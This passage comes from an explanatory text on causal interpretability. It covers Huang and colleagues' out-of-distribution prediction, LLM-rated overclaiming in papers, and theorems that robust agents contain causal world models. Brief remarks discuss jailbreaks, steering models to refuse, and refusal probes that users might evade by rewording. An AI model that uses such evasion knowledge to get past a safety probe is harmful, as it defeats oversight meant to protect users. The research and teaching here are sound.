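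A counterfactual concerns a single case. Suppose a jailbreak has worked, and we ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer explains this failure, but we can't extend it to other prompts without a general model of how activations affect refusals.

Counterfactuals are easier to check in a network than in a patient, because we can rerun the same prompt with different activations. Joshi and colleagues still consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without carefully controlled data, partly because researchers must specify what stays fixed. Testing what a model would have done with different activations in a layer is also much easier than testing what it would have done if it had represented the request as dangerous, because the second test requires knowing which activations encode that the request is dangerous.

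### What the evidence leaves open

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question. If we ask whether a layer affects refusals, one suitable estimand is the refusal rate with the layer overwritten minus the refusal rate with it unchanged. A probe's accuracy at predicting refusals from the layer is a different estimand, so even a perfect probe would not answer our question.

An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. Suppose every cheerful text in our sample is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work. A direction in the activations that separates the two groups might represent mood, topic or a mixture, and these hypotheses form one equivalence class. A cheerful text about work would help us distinguish them, but more texts of the same kind would not. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised,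 that look and weigh the same, so we need a magnet to tell them apart.

### How strongly papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of whether papers claim more than their methods support. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model working under human oversight, extracted 186 claims from 50 papers and rated both the method behind each claim and the claim's wording. For methods, training a probe counted as association and overwriting activations as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual.

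The wording was stronger than the method justified in 53.5% of the claims, usually by one rung. Typically, researchers intervened on a component and then wrote that it "performs" or "encodes" something. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers. Papers about finding circuits had the highest rate, and papers about practical applications had the lowest.

Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then rated the same claims independently. Their agreement was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The target set in advance was above 0.6. All seven agreed about the wording of only 34% of the claims. The share of claims rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across the models.

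The coding rules also conflict with a checklist for researchers in the same paper. The rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. The rules count interchange interventions found by distributed alignment search (DAS) as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence. A paper that swaps activations between runs and concludes that a network encodes a variable would therefore claim too much under the coding rules but have more evidence than it needs under the checklist.

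The study is therefore better evidence of unsettled vocabulary than of exaggeration, and Joshi and colleagues interpret it the same way. They rated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and note that one paper with very strong wording reported results that several other groups had replicated.

### Predicting when a model will be right

Weakening a claim's wording makes it safer but not more useful. Geiger, Harding and Icard want explanations that also predict behaviour on untried inputs, and they treat a failed prediction as a sign that the original test did not measure the intended ability. Such predictions matter for language models because researchers see only a small sample of what a model does, and many tasks, such as summarising a text, have no complete list of cases.

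Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether explanations can help predict a model's behavior on new inputs. They used five tasks, mainly with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion weights. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used DAS on ordinary prompts to locate the algorithm's variables in the model. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as replacing dollars with lira, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be right.

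Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the algorithm's variables on a new input. For sentences in which John gives Mary a drink, the algorithm records whether the giver was introduced first or second, then names the other person. Suppose the giver comes second in a reworded sentence. We copy that sentence's activations for the variable into a run on the familiar sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". If the model computed the variable properly, its answer should change from Mary to John. We repeat this with several familiar sentences, and the more often the answer changes as predicted, the more we trust the model's answer to the reworded sentence.

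Huang and colleagues compared this with two kinds of method that don't require knowing the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other uses a probe trained on right and wrong answers to ordinary prompts. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The confidence column gives the best of four versions, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt.

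| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a price is in a range, new currency | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who received the drink, names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
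| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and scored about 14% higher on average than earlier methods. The price task shows why testing only on familiar prompts can mislead. The probe scored 0.955 when prices were in dollars, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but it fell almost to chance with the new currency. Presumably it had relied on something that accompanied right answers only in the original prompts.

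The advantage was smaller where researchers knew less about the algorithm. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, they knew only how the model handles the format. The method also needs many extra runs of the model for each prediction. It predicts whether an answer will be right, but not which mistake the model will make. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a causal account of familiar cases can be useful on unfamiliar ones.

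Testing on new inputs also helps researchers choose between explanations with equally good interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Variables with higher IIA were generally better predictors of whether the model would answer correctly, but only until IIA came close to 100%. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them just as well before giving a wrong answer. A test on new inputs is a valuable addition to IIA because elaborate enough maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

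### Whether networks contain explanations

If an account of a network can be right or wrong, there must be something for it to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network that generalises contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its internal computations and what they represent. The researcher's job is to extract it. They define a mechanistic explanation of a network by four conditions:

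- It is model-level, so it concerns the network itself. An account of a whole chatbot, with its search tools and its way of choosing words, does not qualify.
- It is ontic, meaning that it cites real things. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" cites something real but gives no steps.
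- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

An explanation can predict a network's outputs without meeting these conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call predicting the outputs behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to match the network's activations at each layer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument for implicit explanations adapts a well-known argument about science. Many philosophers think it would be a miracle if scientific theories predicted so much so well without being at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that it would likewise be a miracle if networks did so well on new cases without representing real features of the world. They also apply the argument to the researcher's account, reasoning that if it correctly predicts what happens at every layer, it is probably close to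 the network's implicit explanation.

The argument is more convincing about the researcher's account than about the network. A network can classify new images of digits correctly by using the colour of the ink, as long as colour and digit remain correlated, so its success doesn't require a true theory of the digits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that a network's implicit explanation is unique. That doesn't follow from the network's success, and in some small networks researchers have found several algorithms that pass the causal tests, which is hard to reconcile with uniqueness.

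Matching layer by layer may also be the wrong test. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, point out that the division into layers is partly an engineering choice and that one step of a computation can span several layers. Their test is instead whether we can reconstruct what each part of the network does from our description of it, to within a chosen margin of error.

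### Simplicity and unifying power

Two teams that studied the same algorithmic task produced explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a list of virtues for choosing in such cases, which they draw from several philosophical traditions. The main ones are:

| Virtue | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Makes the data behind it probable |
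| Precision | Makes narrow predictions that rule out a lot |
| Fruitfulness | Predicts data that nobody had when devising it |
| Consistency | Avoids contradicting itself |
| Simplicity | Uses few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Unification | Connects observations that would otherwise seem separate |
| Being hard to vary | Gets worse, in accuracy minus complexity, with any small change |
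| Lawfulness | Appeals to general principles |

By these standards, they find that circuit explanations do well on accuracy and poorly on unification, since researchers usually study one circuit at a time. They regard all the virtues as signs of truth, but mostly rely on other philosophers to argue for this. Unification and simplicity might only make explanations easier to use, so their connection to truth needs a closer look.

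Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure how well an explanation *E* ties together observations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ by what they call co-explanation:

log P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) − [log P(*x*₁ | *E*) + … + log P(*x*ₙ | *E*)]

Suppose a coin lands heads twice. One explanation is that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Each toss then has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, but the probability of two heads is also 1/2, instead of the 1/4 we would get by multiplying the probabilities for each toss. With logarithms to base 2, the co-explanation is 1. A rival explanation is that both sides are heads. Every probability is then 1, so the co-explanation is 0, even though this explanation fits the tosses better.

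Co-explanation is one part of how well an explanation fits the data. If two explanations were equally plausible beforehand and fit all the data equally well, the more unifying one is no more likely to be true, but it often gives us more to test. If someone claims that the same component does the same job in ten tasks, we can look for it in each task, and the claim becomes credible if it passes those tests.

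How networks learn gives a better reason to treat simplicity as evidence in its own right. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the compact algorithms we tend to propose may resemble the ones that an effective learner finds. The experiments discussed earlier provide evidence that networks tend to learn simple rules, but they measured the simplicity of the rule connecting inputs to outputs, and a network can compute a simple rule in a complicated way. For example, to add two numbers on a clock with 113 hours, most people would add them and subtract 113 if necessary. The trained networks used sines and cosines, so the explanation that is simplest for people would have been wrong.

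Simplicity is therefore evidence for an explanation only if we measure it by what is easy for the network to learn and compute. Gauderis and colleagues measure it by what is easy for the reader, and accept that this depends on the reader's goals and knowledge. They choose the least complex explanation among those that are faithful enough. Used this way, simplicity is a convenience for the reader, which is fine as long as the faithfulness requirement comes first.

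Compact proofs are a way to judge explanations without relying on subjective judgment. Researchers use their explanation to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of answers right. A more faithful explanation gives a stronger guarantee or a proof that takes less computation. In 2025, however, nobody knew how to get informative guarantees this way for much larger models.

### Whether useful results are enough

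Some researchers doubt that they need to settle what a network is really computing. Neel Nanda, who helped work out the clock algorithm from a network's weights, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has moved away from such ambitious projects. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes working directly on problems that matter for AI safety and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. By this standard, a technique is useful if it helps with the task, even if no one can say which variables the network uses.

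This approach has had some successes. Joshi and colleagues mention that researchers have improved the play of chess grandmasters by teaching them concepts extracted from a chess program, and have made models refuse by adding a single direction to their activations. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, also supports it, but warns that the more people optimise for a proxy task, the less it may reflect the goal it stands for. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for.

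Joshi and colleagues argue that a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the technique would work for the proxy but fail for the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes that fail under distribution shift. If we know the equivalence class of explanations that fit our evidence, we can say in advance which changes might cause such a failure.

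This is a good reason not to trust a single proxy, but it does not show that every useful tool needs a full explanation. A pragmatist can add tests with rephrased questions or new kinds of data. The experiment by Huang and colleagues was also a proxy task, and causal knowledge helped with it. How much explanation we need depends on how the inputs are likely to change. A probe that merely correlates with dangerous requests may be good enough for sorting old conversations. But if it has to stop people who reword their requests to get past it, we need to know what it responds to.

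## Whether a system must learn causes in order to generalise

The storm-forecasting network became unreliable when its station moved up a mountain. To forecast well after any such change, it seems to need to learn that the atmosphere drives both the barometer needle and the storm, though a shortcut that involves no causal knowledge might be enough.

The good regulator theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, shows that some optimal controller of a system chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. People often take the theorem to mean that any good controller must have a model of the system. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that the actual result is much weaker, since the function could give the same action in every state. Richens and Everitt prove something closer to the popular version. If an agent, meaning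 a system that chooses actions to achieve something, adapts well to a wide enough range of changes, we can recover a causal model of its environment from its choices.

### Learning about diseases from a doctor's choices

Richens and Everitt describe a decision using a causal model with three kinds of variable: the agent's decision, the environment, and the utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. The agent's policy is its rule for deciding. Its regret is the utility it loses, on average, by not following the best policy:

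regret = E[*U* | best policy] − E[*U* | agent's policy]

One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either of two diseases, *X* and *Y*. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments exist that cure them. Suppose that giving the painkiller, rather than withholding it, changes the utility by these invented amounts:

| Patient has | Change in utility |
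|---|---|
| Neither disease | −1 |
| *X* only | +1 |
| *Y* only | +2 |
| Both | +5 |

We want to find out whether *X* causes *Y*, but we can observe only what the doctor does. We cure *X* in a share *q* of the patients and otherwise leave them alone. We cure both diseases in the rest. The doctor knows *q* but can't tell the two groups apart, so she must treat everyone alike. The painkiller harms the second group, so as we raise *q* from a small value, she withholds it until *q* reaches 2/3.

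At that point the two decisions must be equally good. If *G* is the average benefit in the first group, then

(2/3)*G* − (1/3) × 1 = 0

and *G* is 0.5. Nobody in this group has *X*, so if a proportion *p* of them have *Y*, the average benefit is 2*p* − (1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.5 gives *p* = 0.5. We have learned that P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 0)) is 0.5.

We then repeat the thought experiment, but give everyone in the first group disease *X* instead of curing them of it. This time the doctor switches at *q* = 1/5, so *G* is 4. The average benefit is now 5*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.75. Disease *Y* is more common after we give people *X* than after we cure them of it, so *X* causes *Y*. We could intervene on *Y* in the same way to find out whether *Y* also affects *X*, and how common *X* is. We would then know the causal graph and the probability of every combination of diseases, having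 observed only whether the doctor gives out painkillers.

### Three theorems

The general result concerns local interventions, which change a variable in a way that does not depend on the values of other variables. For example, a local intervention might fix a variable's value or add a constant to it. We can also mix interventions by applying each with some probability, as we did by dividing the patients into groups.

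The first theorem is about optimal agents. If we know the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility. The proof starts with the direct causes of the utility and works backwards. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to control the utility despite disturbances, an agent must account for the effects of the utility's causes, then the effects of the causes of those causes, and so on.

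The second theorem allows for some regret. When the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with it. Suppose the doctor's regret is at most 0.1. Near the switching point, the wrong decision is only slightly worse than the right one, so she might switch anywhere between 60% and 73% instead of at exactly 2/3. We would then estimate *p* as between 0.45 and 0.56. If her regret is at most 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.495 and 0.505. We may miss causal links weaker than these errors, but the method never adds a link that isn't there.

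The third theorem is the converse. Given a causal model that includes all common causes, we can work out the optimal policy after any of these changes, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. We can also do this for any other utility that depends on the same variables. A causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents by letting them choose at random whenever the worse decision stayed within the regret limit. Even when the limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The environments were tiny, and the method used a known utility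 function.

### What the theorems assume

The most important assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that matter to the utility. A painkiller changes how patients feel but not which diseases they have, and labelling a photograph doesn't change what is in it. This assumption excludes most robots, which are built to change their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected later work could remove the restriction, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved a version of the result for agents whose actions do affect their environment.

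The best decision must also depend on the environment. If the painkiller helped every patient, the doctor would always give it and we would learn nothing. Even when this condition holds, the theorems have exceptions. For example, an agent that maximises the average outcome would ignore a variable that changes only how much outcomes vary. Such cases require an exact coincidence among the probabilities and utilities, so the theorems hold for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions have probability zero.

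Richens and Everitt tell the agent which change has occurred. This makes their result stronger, because an agent that has to detect the change itself needs at least as much knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that must detect the change from their own experience alone. Whatever these agents know about the current environment must therefore be in their memory.

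A more serious limitation is that the agent must do well after every local intervention on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. Few real systems face such demanding conditions. Richens and Everitt expect that we could still recover part of the causal model from an agent that is robust to fewer changes. A storm network that is always used at the same station may need no causal knowledge of the weather.

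The theorems also limit what anyone can learn from data. The lender's records, for example, could not show whether living in Hillside itself makes people more likely to repay. So no algorithm could use those records alone to train a model that gave good scores after any intervention, whatever the answer. If one could, we could find out the answer from the records by training the model and examining its scores.

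### Agents with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the agent's goals instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.2, its probability of achieving each goal is at least 80% of the highest possible probability for that goal.

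They proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability *P*, with

|P̂ − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5, a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 20%, the error is at most 0.11. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 90% if it can handle goals of depth 401. For a rare event with *P* = 0.001, however, the first agent's estimate could be off by 0.007, seven times the probability, so an agent can meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare events.

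The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two goals and seeing which it pursues. The version in *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is easy to follow. Suppose a lever opens a door 33% of the time. We ask the agent to pull the lever nine times and have the door open either exactly three times or exactly four, and its first action shows which it is aiming for. An optimal agent picks three because that is more likely, and it picks three again when offered two or three. Both choices are right only if the lever works between 30% and 40% of the time. With 99 pulls instead of nine, we could narrow the range to one percentage point.

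The theorem does not cover agents whose goals all concern the very next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind may reveal nothing about its environment. Suppose lever A opens a door with an unknown probability and lever B never opens it. An agent that wants the door open on the next step should pull A, and one that wants it shut should pull B. These choices are the same whether A works 1% of the time or 99%, so we learn nothing about the probability from them. The doctor also makes only one decision, but we learned from her by varying the mix of patients. When the environment is fixed, the comparisons have to come from goals that span more steps.

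Real agents do very well at some goals and fail completely at others, and the theorem guarantees nothing about such agents. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but a simplified version of the researchers' method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at about the rate that would be expected from the theorem.

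Lu and colleagues proved that an agent's ability must be uneven if the agent is suboptimal and chooses its actions based only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 100%, some goal is deep enough that the agent fails more often than that. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which fixes the depth in advance and whose proof needs only *n* particular goals. But Lu and colleagues' result suggests checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For example, an agent that shops online needs to know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, and it can be wrong about pages it never uses.

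Lu and colleagues prove a tighter error bound for transitions that pass their check. With *P* = 0.5, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 5%, the error is at most 0.025, compared with 0.10 under the original theorem. However, their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so we can use it to check an agent against a world we already understand but not to learn unknown probabilities.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also notes that the goals in the original proof mainly test whether an agent can tell which of two events is more likely, rather than whether it can move around intelligently. An agent might be good at useful tasks but bad at these unusual comparisons, in which case the original theorem would imply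 little about that agent.

### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues say that an agent "contains" a model in the sense that we can calculate the transition probabilities from what the agent would do for each goal, much as we can calculate a triangle's angles from its three side lengths. This does not show that the agent uses these probabilities to plan, or that any group of its activations represents them. An enormous table listing the right action for every state and goal would contain the same model. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how the agent uses its model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

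Still, the result avoids a problem with flexible alignment maps, which can compute things that the network never computed. Richens and colleagues use one fixed algorithm for every agent, and its only input is the policy. The algorithm is not trained on the environment, so whatever it recovers about the transition probabilities must come from the agent's choices. The 2024 method also requires us to know the utility function and the list of variables.

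The two results also recover different amounts of causal knowledge. To pursue many goals, an agent needs to know how likely each outcome is after each of its actions. It might know how often a low needle and a storm occur together after each action without knowing which of them, if either, causes the other. It would need to know that only if someone could interfere with the needle or the weather in a new way. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

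### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the motion of the planets by treating their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of force, which also gave a deeper explanation of how stones fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

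A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It took the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and predicted their next positions. On new solar systems its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it further on a small new dataset, to output the gravitational force on a planet. According to Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces for our own solar system were poor. In a larger experiment, they took five samples of its outputs and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted each one. They got five different formulas, none of them right. One was

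*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

which does not depend on the distance at all. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

This comparison is not entirely fair to the network. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from its positions alone. Vafa and colleagues therefore gave the network two of the correct forces from each test system, so that it only had to work out how the force changed with distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion provides more information about the force. That network's formula was *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is still wrong.

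### The inductive bias probe

Many rules usually fit a small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of them over others. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned how a system works should tend to pick rules based on the system's real state. Their inductive bias probe tests whether it does.

Their simplest example is a walker on a row of five positions, which they call a lattice. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right" are different sequences, but both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. Vafa and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next move in long sequences like these. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this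 with 100 sets of labels and calculated two scores:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A network needs to do well on both scores, since a network that always predicts 0 respects states perfectly but never distinguishes them. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state and 1 is perfect.

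They also tested networks trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares. The networks saw only the list of moves, and the state is the resulting board. In this table, the last row is a transformer that went straight to the labelled examples without learning to predict moves first:

| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
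|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first five networks predicted legal moves 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet they often gave different answers for sequences that led to the same state. The transformer did worse than the other types on the lattice, perhaps because the others keep a running summary of the sequence, which suits the task. In Othello, training on 20 million games didn't help the transformer give the same answer for sequences that led to the same state, and it made the transformer worse at telling different states apart.

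Vafa and colleagues found that, in these failures, the networks tended to give the same answer for different states that allow the same next moves. On the lattice, a walker can make any move from position 2, 3 or 4, so the legal moves don't distinguish these positions. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. All five types of network showed the same pattern in both settings. In terms of causal abstraction, they merged states whose differences don't affect which moves are legal now. The merged states are enough to predict the next legal move, but not to work out who is winning at Othello.

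The scores may understate what the networks have learned. Somebody who understood the board perfectly might still guess that similar boards have similar labels, and would lose points for distinguishing states. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions, such as which player had more tiles. The transformer that had been trained on Othello games answered this question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that hadn't, so its earlier training had clearly taught it something useful about the board.

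Researchers have found a representation of the board in the activations of Othello networks, and have changed a network's moves by editing that representation. This is compatible with the results of the probe, because a network can keep track of the board while it plays and still not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples.

### Why the theorems and the experiment agree

The theorems by Richens and his co-authors are consistent with the results of Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted orbits well, apparently without a world model. The theorems are about performance after interventions or on many long goals, while the network was tested only on ordinary orbits from the same source as its training data. Nobody had changed the sun's mass halfway through a sequence or knocked a planet off course, so the network could succeed without being able to predict the effects of such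 changes. By the 2024 theorem, a network that could keep its regret low after every such intervention, in a task that meets the assumptions, would have to contain the causal model.

The two groups also mean different things by "world model". Richens and colleagues mean any accurate estimate of how likely each next state is. The orbit network predicts the next positions very accurately, so on familiar orbits it has something close to a world model in this sense. Vafa and colleagues instead test whether the network's behaviour on new tasks depends on the true state (for planets, their masses, relative positions and velocities), and a network that predicts accurately can still fail this test.

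None of this is strong evidence about the most capable systems. The orbit network was small and was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the path of a planet with ten force values filled in and asked for the rest, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. But the test used only five solar systems, newer models have since replaced all three, and a model could know Newton's law and still fail to recognise an unlabelled quantity.

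### Getting a network from Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed partly because of how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated, so it had to learn which positions were close together. It never learned this well. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the *x* coordinate from the network's internal representation of these symbols, the *R*² was only 0.86. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

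Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain numbers instead. Small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away, but adding random noise to the positions during training largely prevented this. The networks now predicted well, but they still worked more like Kepler's model of elliptical orbits than Newton's model of forces. When the networks were given the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from their activations with an *R*² of about 0.998, compared with about 0.9 for the forces.

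The result reversed when Liu and colleagues let the network see only the last two positions. Newton's laws need no more than that, because over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × (Δ*t*)²

Probes could now recover the forces with an *R*² of about 0.999, but the dimensions of the ellipse with only about 0.9. A general restriction to recent inputs was enough to change what the network learned, so the result doesn't mean that large transformers can't learn physics or that they need Newton's law built in.

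The evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the network uses the forces to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem to a single planet and a sun of fixed mass.

Networks that saw 100 positions made smaller errors than the more Newtonian network, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. If we had judged the networks only by how well they predicted ordinary orbits, we would have chosen the Keplerian ones.

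The advantage should reverse if an asteroid hits the planet. An ellipse fitted to positions from before and after the collision would be wrong, but the formula above would work again once the network had seen two positions after the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the mechanism is what allows a model to generalise to situations very unlike its training data. Their experiments did not include a collision or any other intervention on the planet.

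## Training systems to learn causal variables

Most photographs show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. A network trained on such photographs can score well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will then miss an obvious cow on a beach. The theorem that robust agents must learn causal models doesn't provide a training method that avoids this error, because it only describes what such an agent has learned.

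*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that starts by keeping data from different sources apart. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass is a good clue in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it might fail somewhere else. Engineers normally pool and shuffle their data, which destroys this information.

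### One predictor for every environment

In this literature, an environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as one country's photographs. Arjovsky and colleagues begin with an example in which *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂:

*X*₁ = noise with variance *v*

*Y* = *X*₁ + noise with variance *v*

*X*₂ = *Y* + noise with variance 1

We want to predict *Y*, and we have data from two environments, one with *v* = 10 and one with *v* = 20. The best linear prediction from both variables is

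(*X*₁ + *vX*₂) / (*v* + 1)

This gives *X*₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. If we use *X*₁ alone, its best weight is 1 in both.

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the pooled data. The resulting predictor relies mostly on *X*₂, because adding *X*₂ cuts the average squared error in the first environment from 10 to about 0.9. But *X*₂ is an effect of *Y*. If someone sets *X*₂ to a million, the predictor will be wrong by more than 900,000, while a prediction from *X*₁ will be as good as before.

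Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) extends the idea to networks. It divides a network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. Let *R*ₑ be the average error in environment *e*. IRM looks for the Φ and *w* that

minimise the sum of *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ) over the training environments,

provided that no other classifier on top of Φ would do better than *w* in any of them.

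Enforcing this condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every environment at every step of training. The practical version instead multiplies the network's output by a number *s*, fixed at 1, and calculates how fast the error in each environment would change if *s* changed. If 1 is the best multiplier everywhere, these slopes are all zero. Training therefore minimises

the sum over environments of *R*ₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of *R*ₑ(*s*Φ) at *s* = 1)²

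where λ determines how much invariance matters compared with accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues connect invariance to causation by considering all interventions that leave the average relation between *Y* and its direct causes intact. A predictor stays optimal under all of them only if it uses just those direct causes. This turns the philosophers' idea of invariance into a training objective, but a few training environments may not be varied enough to reveal which relations are invariant. For linear models with *d* inputs and a representation that keeps *r* independent features, guaranteeing that they do requires more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* suitably different environments. With 20 inputs and 10 features, that is more than 12. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks.

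### Coloured digits

Their best-known test uses pictures of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the researchers flip a random quarter of the labels. They then colour each digit red or green to match its label, with a different error rate in each environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. A network could use either clue:

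| Clue | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

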